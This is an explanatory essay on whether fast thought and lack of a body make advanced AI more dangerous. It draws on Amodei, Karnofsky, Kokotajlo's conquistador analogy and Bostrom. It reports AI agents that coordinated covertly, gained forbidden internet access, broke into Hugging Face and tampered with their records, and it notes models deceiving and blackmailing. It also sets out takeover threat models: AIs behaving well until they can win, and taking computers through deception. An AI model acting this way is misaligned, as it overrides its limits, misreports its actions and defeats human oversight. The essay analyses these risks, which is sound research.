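# Whether speed of thought and embodiment change the risks posed by advanced AI systems

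## The country of geniuses and the terms of the comparison

Many arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) share a picture of advanced AI: a very large population of highly capable minds that run as software in data centers, think much faster than people and have no bodies. These arguments rely heavily on the speed and the lack of a body, but people disagree about whether each feature makes AI more or less dangerous. Fast thought could let AI systems act before people can respond, or it could be mostly wasted while they wait for slower events in the world. Lacking a body could leave AI helpless away from a computer, or could make it harder to find and stop. To see how much of the danger depends on these features, we can ask whether advanced AI would be less dangerous if it thought no faster than people do and had bodies.

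### Amodei's definition of powerful AI

The best-known statement of the picture comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He defined "powerful AI" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay about the benefits AI could bring, and repeated the definition almost word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay about the risks.

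Amodei defines powerful AI as a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It has every tool that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can independently carry out tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. The computers that trained the model can then run millions of copies of it, which can work on unrelated jobs or cooperate as human colleagues do. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

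In Amodei's definition, each copy takes in information and produces actions at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the response time of the physical world, or of the software it deals with, may limit it. It has no physical embodiment apart from "living on a computer screen", but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design robots for its own use. Much of the later disagreement is about how much those delays would slow it down and how much it could do in the physical world without a body of its own.

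In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei explains that the figure of 10 to 100 is roughly the speed of the AI systems of the time, which could read a page of text in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds. Larger models tend to run more slowly, but better chips speed them up, and until then the two effects had roughly canceled out. The figure therefore measures how quickly a model reads and writes text, not how quickly it finishes a piece of work. A model that writes out pages of reasoning before each decision, or needs five attempts where an expert needs one, loses part of its speed advantage.

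### How the thought experiment is built

In the 2026 essay, Amodei asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser to a major state when, around 2027, a literal country of geniuses appears somewhere in the world. It has, say, 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist. At this stage of the comparison the geniuses are human, so they have bodies and think at human speed.

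Amodei then adapts the analogy to AI. The geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something quite alien. The country also has a time advantage because AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", and it takes ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. Amodei asks what the adviser should worry about, given these conditions. He discusses the geniuses' lack of bodies only later, when he considers whether the country could take over the world. He calls it the best possible counterargument, and replies in a few lines that AI could use or build robots and may not need them.

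The order of these steps matters because readers first judge the threat by imagining 50 million embodied people operating at ordinary human speed. They then carry that alarm over to something faster and bodiless, and Amodei never says how much each change adds to or subtracts from the danger. He clearly treats speed as increasing it, but he treats the lack of bodies as an objection to answer, which concedes that this lack, taken alone, might reduce the danger.

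The speed figures do not fit together well either. The definition, which Amodei quotes earlier in the same essay, gives 10 to 100 times human speed. The thought experiment gives hundreds of times, and then, in the same sentence, a ten-to-one advantage. Amodei doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the advantage falls to ten because the country spends most of its time waiting for the rest of the world, or perhaps he just wanted a cautious number. The choice greatly changes the country's effective size. At ten times human speed, 50 million minds do the thinking of 500 million people, while at 200 times they do the thinking of 10 billion, which is more than everyone alive.

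The figure of 50 million has a similar problem. Amodei's definition refers to "millions" of copies, and he doesn't show how he gets from there to 50 million people. Five million copies at ten times human speed would do the thinking of 50 million people. If he reached the number that way, rather than by expecting bigger clusters of computers, then adding a tenfold time advantage counts the speed twice. The number is probably best read as "a medium-sized country", and arguments shouldn't depend much on it.

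Shorter versions of the image leave out parts of it. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Country of geniuses in a data center* (2026), published in Fortune the day after the essay, credits every AI cluster with the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners in its headline but mentions speed only in the body. At a summit in New Delhi the following month, according to Hindustan Times' *Country of geniuses in the data centre* (2026), Amodei described agents "more capable than most humans at most things" that "can coordinate at superhuman speed". This description sets a much lower bar for skill, and the speed it mentions is that of coordination between agents, which is not quite the same as how fast each agent thinks.

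The pace of AI progress is a different kind of speed from these. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He is contrasting legislation, which takes years, with the rate at which new AI models improve on old ones. A model could think at the same speed as a person and still have a much better successor six months later.

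### The five dangers, takeover and misalignment

Amodei's national security adviser has five things to worry about:

1. **Autonomy risks.** The country has hostile goals of its own and could dominate the world through weapons, cyber operations, influence or manufacturing.
2. **Misuse for destruction.** The country follows instructions, and terrorists or other malicious people use it to do far more damage than they could alone.
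3. **Misuse for seizing power.** A dictator or a rogue company controls the country and uses it to gain power over everyone else.
4. **Economic disruption.** The country trades peacefully and is so productive that it causes mass unemployment or concentrates wealth in very few hands.
5. **Indirect effects.** The country's inventions change the world so quickly that some of the changes destabilize it.

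Two terms associated with autonomy risks, *takeover* and *misalignment*, recur throughout the debate. A takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control over human societies against people's will. Amodei counts control won through influence as well as control won by force. Misalignment means that an AI system acts on goals, or falls into patterns of behavior, that its developers did not intend and would reject. A takeover by the AI systems themselves requires both misalignment and the means to succeed. Misuse for destruction or for seizing power does not require misalignment, because the danger in those cases is that the AI does what the wrong person tells it to do.

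People disagree about how likely misalignment is. The classic argument for expecting it is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system that learns to pursue many different goals will also learn to pursue power. Amodei thinks this argument relies on too many hidden assumptions to show that misalignment is inevitable, or even probable. He also rejects the opposite view, that AI trained to follow instructions could never do anything dangerous unprompted. Developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat by hacking the software environments around them, and he describes training as closer to growing something than to building it. He thinks some of the strange behavior that training produces will be coherent, persistent and destructive, and that this is enough to make the risk real.

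Speed and embodiment have no obvious bearing on any of that. Slowing a model down does not change the goals it learned. Speed and embodiment mainly affect how much a misaligned system, or a person misusing an obedient one, could do before anyone intervened.

Slower AI might have fewer motives for takeover as well as weaker means. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* sets out conditions under which an AI system would have reason to seek power. One is that the system cares about consequences far enough into the future for a takeover plan to succeed and for the power to be of some use afterwards. A system that cares only about the coming year meets this condition if the plan takes a month. If slow thinking and the need to travel stretch the plan to fifteen years, that system has no reason to start. How much this helps depends on how far ahead such systems would care about outcomes,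 since one with very long-term goals would be willing to wait.

### Serial speed, copies and total output

"Fast AI" can mean several things, and people often switch between meanings mid-argument. *Serial speed* is how fast one copy, compared with a person, works through steps that each depend on the one before. The number of *copies* is how many instances of the model run at once. *Total output* is the product of the two, or how much thinking all the copies do per day.

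Fifty million copies running at human speed and 500,000 copies running at 100 times human speed produce the same total output, but they are good at different things. If a problem requires a year of human-speed reasoning in which every step builds on the last, a single fast copy finishes it in under four days. The 50 million slow copies still need the year, because they can't work on the steps in parallel. But they can give their full attention to 50 million conversations at once, or stand guard in 50 million places.

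However, a fast copy can do the work of many slow ones by switching between tasks. People take a while to answer, so one copy at 100 times human speed could keep up dozens of conversations without anyone noticing a delay. Slow copies have no equivalent way to speed up the year-long chain. At equal total output, then, the fast population can do nearly everything the slow one can, and some things it can't. The exception is work that requires physical presence. Speed and embodiment interact here, because a mind that can act through only one body can't use its spare thinking time to run another.

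Even when people can divide a job, each additional worker helps less. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) treats the number of workers, the time each has to work in sequence and the quality of the workers as separate quantities. It describes a hypothetical AI company with a research staff of 200,000 AI copies, each 50 times as fast as a person, for a total output of 10 million people. It assumes that growing from 800 to 4,000 researchers multiplies the effective labor by $5^{0.7}$, or about 3.1, and that growing from 4,000 to 200,000 multiplies it by $50^{0.3}$, or about 3.2. The second expansion is ten times larger in proportion but has hardly more effect than the first. The exponents are guesses about research work, where colleagues duplicate one another's efforts and wait for one another's results. The losses would presumably be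 much smaller for answering phones or sending fraudulent emails.

The figure of 50 also covers more than how fast an AI copy works. It includes a factor of three for working around the clock and an allowance for copies being better at coordinating and at passing easy tasks to weaker models. Dividing by three leaves a speed advantage of at most 17 during the hours when a human colleague is also working.

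Within limits, whoever owns the chips can choose between running more copies of an AI and running each copy faster. In Greenblatt and Lifland's scenario, running one AI researcher at 50 times human speed takes about ten H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centers. The same chips could run at least 50 such researchers at human speed, and probably more, because chips are more efficient when each copy runs more slowly.

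Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, explains where this trade comes from. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, out of memory. A single reading can serve many users at once, which is why running many copies together is cheap. To make each copy faster, the operator spreads the model over more chips, so that each chip has less to read. But the chips must then exchange results at every layer of the model, and the exchange takes longer the more of them there are. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, with $N$ chips, the time per token is

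$$t(N) = a\,(\sqrt{N} - 1) + \frac{m}{N},$$

where $m$ is the time one chip would need to read the whole model and $a$ reflects the delay in passing results between chips. The second term shrinks as $N$ grows, and the first one rises. The total is smallest at $N = (2m/a)^{2/3}$, and past that point extra chips make the model slower no matter how much anyone is willing to pay. At this top speed each token costs about three times as much chip time as it would in the cheapest arrangement.

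With realistic details added, Erdil estimates that the top speed of five well-known models on H100 chips is between 106 and 215 tokens a second. For one of them, Llama 3.1 405B, he estimates that the most commercially sensible speed is 61 tokens a second. That is fast enough to fill a 500-word page in about 11 seconds, which agrees reasonably well with Amodei's footnote. The top speed for another of these models rose only from 105 tokens a second on the V100 chip to 152 on the H100, which is two generations newer. These results are for one family of chips, and companies such as Groq build specialized chips with a different design. Still, adding chips lets more copies of a given model run, with no obvious limit, but soon stops making each copy faster.

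Two warnings apply to this arithmetic. First, people who say "human-level AI" often assume superhuman speed without saying so. A commenter on the forum post *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* makes this complaint and points out that the first machines with human intelligence could just as well run fifty times slower than people. Second, counting copies as if they were people may be misleading. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* (2025), on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that one AI instance may be far more capable than one person, so a small number might be enough to be dangerous. It adds that once computers can do something, they can usually do it fast and in bulk soon after. If that holds for thinking in general, AI would run at human speed only briefly unless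 somebody took steps to prolong that stage.

### Degrees of embodiment

Having a body is also a matter of degree. Researchers who design robots for use around people have sorted this out more carefully than most writers on AI risk. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019), for instance, distinguishes physical, virtual and disembodied agents. For questions about danger, what counts most is how the AI reaches the physical world, and there are roughly three possibilities:

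- **Screen only.** The AI reads, writes, talks and uses software. Anything physical that happens as a result happens because a person did it.
- **Remote control.** The AI runs in a data center and operates machines elsewhere, such as a laboratory robot, a drone or a car. It can drop one machine and pick up another.
- **One mind, one body.** The AI senses and acts through a single machine and goes where that machine goes.

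Amodei describes his powerful AI as having no physical embodiment, but it fits the category of AI that controls machines remotely. It therefore makes sense to count remote control as disembodied. An AI steering a drone from a data center loses a tool if the drone crashes, whereas an AI with only one body loses its only means of acting if that body is destroyed. An AI with one body also has to recharge, fit through doors and be in one place at a time, and the police can seize it.

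Robot designers have names for more specific arrangements of agents and bodies. *Robot-Wearable Conversation Hand-off for Navigation* (2026) describes user studies that Luria and colleagues ran on several of them in 2019. In *one-for-one*, each agent has its own body; in *one-for-all*, a single agent serves every body; and in *re-embodiment*, one agent moves from body to body. *I am both here and there* (2023), a study of disabled workers who operated several robots in a café from a distance, adds *parallel embodiment*, in which one operator controls two or more bodies at once. People find this hard because they have to split their attention, though it is much easier when all the bodies perform the same action. A mind with 100 times the serial speed would presumably have far less trouble. A robot army with a million bodies could therefore be run by a million separate minds or by a handful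 of very fast ones, and the two might look the same from the outside.

### Four combinations

Crossing speed with embodiment gives four cases.

| | Disembodied | Embodied |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Amodei's country in a datacenter, with remote control of whatever machines it can reach | Robots that think 10 to 100 times as fast as people, with limbs that move only as fast as motors allow |
| **Human speed** | Tens of millions of brilliant remote workers whom nobody ever meets in person | Tens of millions of brilliant robots, each with one body and a human pace of thought |

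Most of the literature is about the top left cell. Comparing it with the cell below, where the AI still has no body and can still reach machines over a network, shows what speed contributes, and comparing it with the cell to its right shows what the lack of a body contributes. The bottom right cell differs in both ways, so if the danger is lower there, that comparison alone does not show which difference is responsible.

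The bottom right cell is the human-speed, embodied case, in which many AI systems have the skill of Amodei's geniuses, but each thinks at about human pace and acts through one physical body. Several settings are still open, and the answer can depend on them.

The comparison has to specify the number of robots. Keeping Amodei's 50 million copies and removing a tenfold speed advantage cuts total output to a tenth. Keeping total output the same would take 500 million robots, which would be a very different country. Keeping 50 million is the natural choice because it leaves his opening image unchanged. The comparison also has to account for rest. A robot that thinks at human pace and never sleeps can work something like three times as many hours as a person, so "human speed" has to mean speed per hour, not per week.

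How the robots may communicate is harder to settle. Robots with hands can use phones and keyboards, as people do. But if they can also use radio to send each other, in a few seconds, everything they have learned, they regain part of the speed the case was meant to remove, namely the fast coordination Amodei described in his New Delhi speech. The strict version of the case has them talk and write at a human rate. It also excludes re-embodiment, in which a destroyed robot's memories are loaded from a backup into a new body the next morning, because the body would then no longer be much of a constraint.

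The comparison leaves the AIs' motives as open as Amodei did. On the strict settings, the AIs closely resemble the 50 million people he first imagined, before he added any time advantage. They differ in that somebody has to manufacture their bodies, and whoever holds the software can install the same mind in every new one.

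## The view that numbers and skill are enough at human speed

Amodei expects his readers to be alarmed by 50 million brilliant people even before he gives them any advantage in speed. Some people share that alarm and think AI would be dangerous even if no copy ever thought faster or better than the most capable humans. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and is married to the president of Anthropic, has made this case in the most detail. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he says that anyone who doubts that "superintelligence" means much can ignore the idea. He thinks AI that only matched the most capable humans would be dangerous because developers could make huge numbers of copies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would call the result a collective superintelligence, as opposed to a fast one.

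### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky set out the argument in a 2022 essay. He supposes that developers build the first human-level system around 2036, and that it can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. He also supposes that such systems work together to overthrow humanity. He sets aside why they would do this and asks only whether they would succeed.

He starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. For both costs he uses a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the needs of human-level AI partly by comparison with the brain. Training takes about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes about $10^{14}$ operations per second. If the developer puts the same amount of computing into running copies, it gets

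$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\ \text{per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

of work, or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. Nothing in the calculation requires a copy to work faster than a person.

The copies then multiply. They can do the work of well-paid scientists, engineers and traders, and use the money they earn to rent computers for more copies. They can also research how to run AI with less computing power. If they halve the computing power each copy needs, the same computers can run twice as many. Karnofsky expects people to make many of the copies themselves, because it will be profitable.

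For the last step, the conflict, Karnofsky compares the AIs to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids isolated and hopeless attacks until it sees a chance to win. Until then the AIs behave well, and their numbers and responsibilities grow. People can switch off the computers the AIs run on, so the AIs first need computers that people can't reach. He thinks they could get these through human allies or by deceiving the companies that run them. They could then build up money, weapons and more allies until they could defeat everyone else.

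Keeping the number of copies low would not reassure Karnofsky much either. If many computers could run human-level AI but most weren't doing so, a single escaped copy would have plenty of room to multiply.

His argument doesn't depend on AIs thinking fast, but it does depend on their numbers and abilities growing fast. He told Wiblin and Harris that he "wouldn't really be that worried" if AI spent a decade close to human ability, another at about human ability and a third slightly above it, because people could adapt as they went. He expects the change to take months or years instead.

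Could human-speed copies cause such growth through numbers alone? Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a standard model from the economics of innovation to estimate how AI that does its own research would affect the pace of progress:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software and $E$ is the amount of research labor. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra labor helps, and $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, labor grows in proportion to software quality, and progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Historical estimates for three areas of AI research average 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one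 before, and progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

This result depends on having enough data and enough chips for experiments, and for two of the three areas the plausible range includes values at which progress would fade. It also depends on counting a million slow researchers and 10,000 fast ones as the same amount of labor. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, but Greenblatt and Lifland guessed that each doubling of staff adds less than the last. If they are right, a population that can grow only by adding more human-speed copies would gain much less from growing, and the loop might slow down.

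### How many AI workers existing computers could run

In 2022 no AI system could do much skilled work unaided, so Karnofsky had to rely on guesses about the brain. Researchers can now start from the systems themselves. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2025, estimated that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, then worked out how many tokens correspond to one day of human work.

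The estimate converted tokens into workers in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, the same output equals the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Combining the two methods gave a central estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks AI could already do, so it doesn't mean OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

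Chan and colleagues applied a similar method to AI research in September 2026. They estimated OpenAI's daily output at about 10 trillion tokens and divided it by the half a million tokens that models typically produced on research tasks lasting up to a working day. The result was 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for a tenfold error either way.

Two estimates for the whole world are surprisingly low. In the newsletter post *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed assumes that an H100 chip does an hour of expert human work in half an hour, again only on tasks that models can do. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) bases its figure partly on how many AI workers the industry's revenue of about $90 billion a year would pay for. This method measures what customers were buying more than what the computers could do.

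| Estimate | Computers counted | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Those that train the first human-level system, around 2036 | About 300 million |
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's, 2025 | 7 million |
| Chan and colleagues | OpenAI's, 2026 | 20 million |
| caseymilkweed | The world's, end of 2024 | 8 million |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | The world's, early 2026 | 6.8 million |

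The rows measure different things. Epoch AI's 7 million workers each do an eight-hour day, but the computers run around the clock, so only about 2.3 million copies would be working at human pace at any moment. The newsletter's 8 million already counts copies working at the same time. After adjusting for this difference, the newsletter's assumptions about what a chip can do are only two or three times as pessimistic as Epoch AI's.

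Epoch AI's estimate assumed that OpenAI was running its models on the equivalent of 480,000 H100s. By January 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Scaling the estimate up to all of those chips gives a rough upper limit of around 220 million AI workers, if the chips did nothing else. That is close to Karnofsky's figure, although he expected a single developer to reach it.

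Karnofsky's route to that figure no longer works so well. Rough numbers in the philosopher Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) imply that training a model at the level of GPT-4 takes about as much computing as having it write 10 trillion tokens. OpenAI's computers write that many in about a day. If each AI worker writes half a million tokens per working day, the computing that trained the model would support 20 million workers for one day, or about 55,000 for a year. Karnofsky's figure is more than 5,000 times as large. He assumed a far more expensive training run, and he didn't foresee how many tokens models would write while working through a task. If the AI population turns out to be large, it will be mainly because companies have bought enormous numbers of chips to serve their customers.

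The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, and OpenAI's grew about fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If the world's stock kept tripling every year, the 220 million would overtake the 5 billion people of working age in about three years, even if AI got no cheaper to run. But Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projects hundreds of millions of AI systems with stable goals, personality and intelligence by the early 2030s, and possibly billions by 2050. He thinks people's interest in having these systems will limit their number more than computing will. He counts virtual friends and game characters as well as workers, and expects robots to make up only a small share.

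### Fewer copies, or slower ones

All these estimates depend on human-level AI costing about as much to run as today's systems. Ord mainly argues that it may cost much more. Developers used to improve their models mostly by training bigger ones on more data. Since 2024 they have also improved them by letting them reason longer about each task. If a model reaches human level only by using 100 times as much computing per task, the same computers can handle only a hundredth as many tasks at once. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers would fall to 70,000.

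The owner could instead keep the same number of copies and let each take 100 times as long. Amodei's 10 to 100 times human speed would then fall to about 0.1 to 1 times human speed. On this view, the human-speed case might fairly describe the first human-level systems because of cost, even if nobody deliberately slowed them down.

The first such systems might also cost more than the people they could replace. They would then spread slowly, and Ord thinks safety researchers would have a chance to study them and demonstrate them to world leaders before they transformed society. The high cost would also remove the early profits that the second step of Karnofsky's argument relies on.

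Ord's point implies a delay and makes a sudden jump to 300 million copies less likely, but it doesn't put a lasting limit on the population. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a hundredfold cost penalty disappears in under two years. The newest and most capable systems could still be scarce at any given time, because developers will keep finding ways to use more computing on hard problems. But a system that was only just good enough to worry about would not stay scarce for long.

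### What copies have that a nation lacks

Even at human speed, 50 million copies of an AI system would differ from a country of 50 million people in how skills spread among them. A country has a few outstanding surgeons and many people who know nothing about surgery. Each new surgeon has to learn everything from the beginning, which takes about 30 years from birth. A developer pays to train an AI surgeon once, and every copy is as good as the first. If the developer then needs 10 million chemists, it can have them as soon as one copy has learned chemistry.

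Copies could also pool what they learn on the job. Epoch AI points out that millions of AI workers doing this could accumulate knowledge much more quickly than people do. A human doctor learns from a few thousand patients a year and passes on a small part of that in lectures and papers. The strict human-speed case rules out this rapid pooling but still allows copying.

A human population also takes two decades to raise each new worker, and rarely grows by more than 3% a year. Only computers and the cost of running them limit the number of AI copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI does all AI research, efficiency gains at the present pace would multiply the automated research workforce a hundredfold in months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Because copies can multiply this fast and don't sleep, a human-speed population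 of them could still do a great deal that no country has ever done.

Whether AIs would share values is harder to assess. Countries contain parties, classes, religions and families that want different things, and conspiracies often fail because somebody talks. Copies of a single model have the same training, so if one is hostile to people, the others probably are too. Models from different companies might also resemble each other more than they resemble us, because the companies train them in similar ways. Karnofsky says it is unclear whether AIs would share goals or find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans, but he considers both reasonably likely.

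There is now some direct evidence about coordination. Chan and colleagues report that in 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, coordinated through it, gained internet access they weren't supposed to have, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. So copies can start working together without being asked, and against their developer's wishes. But these agents all had similar tasks, and cooperating helped with them, so the episode is much weaker evidence about whether copies would keep cooperating for years, or when their tasks conflicted.

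Identical values don't guarantee shared goals, either. Two copies that each want their own assignment to succeed will compete for the same computers, just as two equally selfish twins will fight over an inheritance. Being alike also makes the AIs easier to counter, because an argument or a trap that works on one copy will probably work on the rest, and researchers who catch one copy plotting learn something about all of them. A human conspiracy of 50 million people would be harder to keep secret, but catching one member would tell investigators less about the others.

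### The balance-of-power objection

Large populations of capable people already exist, and none of them rules the world. China and India each have roughly three times as many working-age people as there are AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario, along with armies, factories and scientists. They haven't conquered everyone else because other countries have armies and scientists too, and because their own people don't all want the same thing. AI seems likely to be divided in the same way. If many companies and governments have their own AI systems, then any group of copies that tries to seize power will face other copies working for everyone else.

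Karnofsky accepts this as a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about AI and military technology. He thinks it fails if the AIs collectively want something different from what people want and are willing to cooperate to get it. The copies a government relies on for defense would then be on the other side. The relevant comparison would be between the number and resources of all the AIs and those of all the humans, no matter how many companies own the AIs.

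The disagreement is about who would side with whom. If AIs side with each other against people, a balance of power among companies or countries gives little protection. If AIs mostly side with the people they work for, a hostile group of 50 million copies would be like one more dangerous country in a world that already has some. Karnofsky's hopeful scenario is of the second kind. He told Wiblin and Harris that if safe AIs outnumbered dangerous ones, the world might look much like today's, in which law-abiding people keep a minority of bad ones in check. He accepts that a balance of power can work among AIs but doubts that enough of them will be on our side, and we can't tell whether they will be just from knowing that they think at human speed.

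A balance could also fail if one owner gets too far ahead. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while no one can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else, and that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Ownership of AI computing is currently fairly spread out. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI developers use less than half of it, although OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry as a whole.

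Rivalry among AIs might not help people. Animals sometimes benefit when human armies fight each other, but humans still decide what happens to the animals. Some of history's most successful conquerors also spent much of their time fighting their own side.

### What the conquistadors show

The argument so far has relied on there being enormous numbers of AIs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the AI takeover scenario *AI 2027*, argued in a 2020 essay that a small force can sometimes succeed. His examples are three conquests of the early 1500s, all by embodied people who thought at human speed.

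In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with some 500 men (the textbook Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World* gives 600). The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000 inhabitants and controlled an empire of several million. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. He then left the city to defeat a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and recruited the survivors. After the Aztecs drove him out, he organized an uprising among peoples who resented Aztec rule. He took the city in 1521, and the Spanish later betrayed their allies and ruled the whole region.

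Francisco Pizarro followed a similar plan in Peru in 1532, with 168 soldiers. He approached the Inca emperor with promises of peace, captured him in an ambush, gave orders through him for months, and then killed him and ruled through a puppet. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand men, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. In several battles his opponents had more cannons and gunpowder than he did.

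Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains part of this, but doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment would have conquered Mexico. He suggests the rest was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Spanish and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests. They knew whom to ally with and when they could get away with breaking a promise, and their opponents often misjudged them. He concludes that an AI with a moderate advantage in technology and cunning might take over without new weapons or vast numbers. It might start as an adviser to one human faction and gradually become the real ruler.

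Kokotajlo says he is not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI. The most common criticism is that he underrates disease, since Europeans brought smallpox to people who had no immunity to it. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says the epidemic in Tenochtitlán helped Cortés take the city as much as military resources and strategy did. Critics of the essay add that in Peru the epidemic arrived before Pizarro, killed the previous emperor and his heir, and set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. One of them draws a different lesson for AI, which is to worry about engineered pandemics that kill people and leave machines unharmed.

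Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had been in their capital, that it killed his allies as well, and that he still had to fight a huge army to win. He argued that the Spanish would have been vastly outnumbered even if disease had cut the empires' strength by 90%. His critics answered that a society that loses 90% of its people keeps much less than a tenth of its strength, because its government, army and food supply break down together. Disease played no part in Afonso's success, but he captured ports and never tried to hold a whole empire. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

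The size of the armies is a bigger problem for the comparison. At the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, who made up about 99% of his army. The Spaniards led a rebellion against the empire and took the gains, more than they overpowered it themselves. This suggests that human allies would matter more to an AI than robot soldiers or large numbers of copies, and that a takeover would be easiest where people are already fighting each other.

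The Aztecs also knew nothing about Spain and had no influence over how Cortés thought or what he wanted. People, by contrast, build and test AI systems, read much of their output and own the computers they run on. But Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed, while AI systems have read most of what people have written about themselves.

These conquests were slow by the standards of stories about AI. Cortés needed two years and Afonso about seven, and the Spanish took four decades to secure Peru. Their opponents had plenty of time to respond, and some did. Manco Inca, a puppet ruler the Spanish had installed in Peru, escaped, raised a rebellion and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But the Spanish already held the capital, and he never retook it.

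## The view that faster thought changes the danger

Cortés took two years to conquer the Aztec Empire, which gave his opponents time to learn from what he did. Some people who worry about AI think fast thought would matter mainly because opponents would lose such chances to learn. With the same men and weapons, a commander who thought 100 times as fast as everyone else would have the equivalent of more than three months to consider each day's events before the next day began. He could rehearse every negotiation for weeks and would rarely have to improvise. His soldiers would march no faster, and how much that matters is a separate dispute.

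### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known account of fast minds, distinguishes three ways of being far more intelligent than people. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves with more minds or better organization. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things no other animal can. Amodei's country of geniuses has something of all three, and slowing its thought to a human pace would remove only the first.

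Bostrom's simplest example of speed is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to think as the original did. Milan (2024) quotes the passage in *On the potential of superfast minds*. An emulation running at 10,000 times biological speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The thesis figure is about right, since four years of unbroken work would take three and a half hours at that speed. If a friend dropped a teacup, it would seem to the emulation to fall for several hours, long enough to order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. A one-meter fall would actually seem to last about an hour and a quarter.

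A fast mind couldn't catch a falling cup unless it had an equally fast hand. Bostrom suggests that fast minds would partly get around this by being very small or living in virtual surroundings. He also argues that each of the three forms of superintelligence is best at different tasks but could eventually create the other two, and so indirectly achieve the same results. If he is right, a population of human-speed AIs with enough skill could start building fast ones. Keeping AI slow would then work only as long as someone prevented that.

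Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives another reason why speeding minds up should generally do more than adding minds: the members of a group have to spend time communicating. Even on a simple task like finding a fact on the internet, one person at ten times normal speed would finish ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching separately would finish only a little sooner than one. Grace considers the objection that groups bring together different knowledge and approaches, and answers that one fast mind could try different approaches in turn. That seems optimistic, because people who are stuck on a problem often stay stuck no matter how much time they have.

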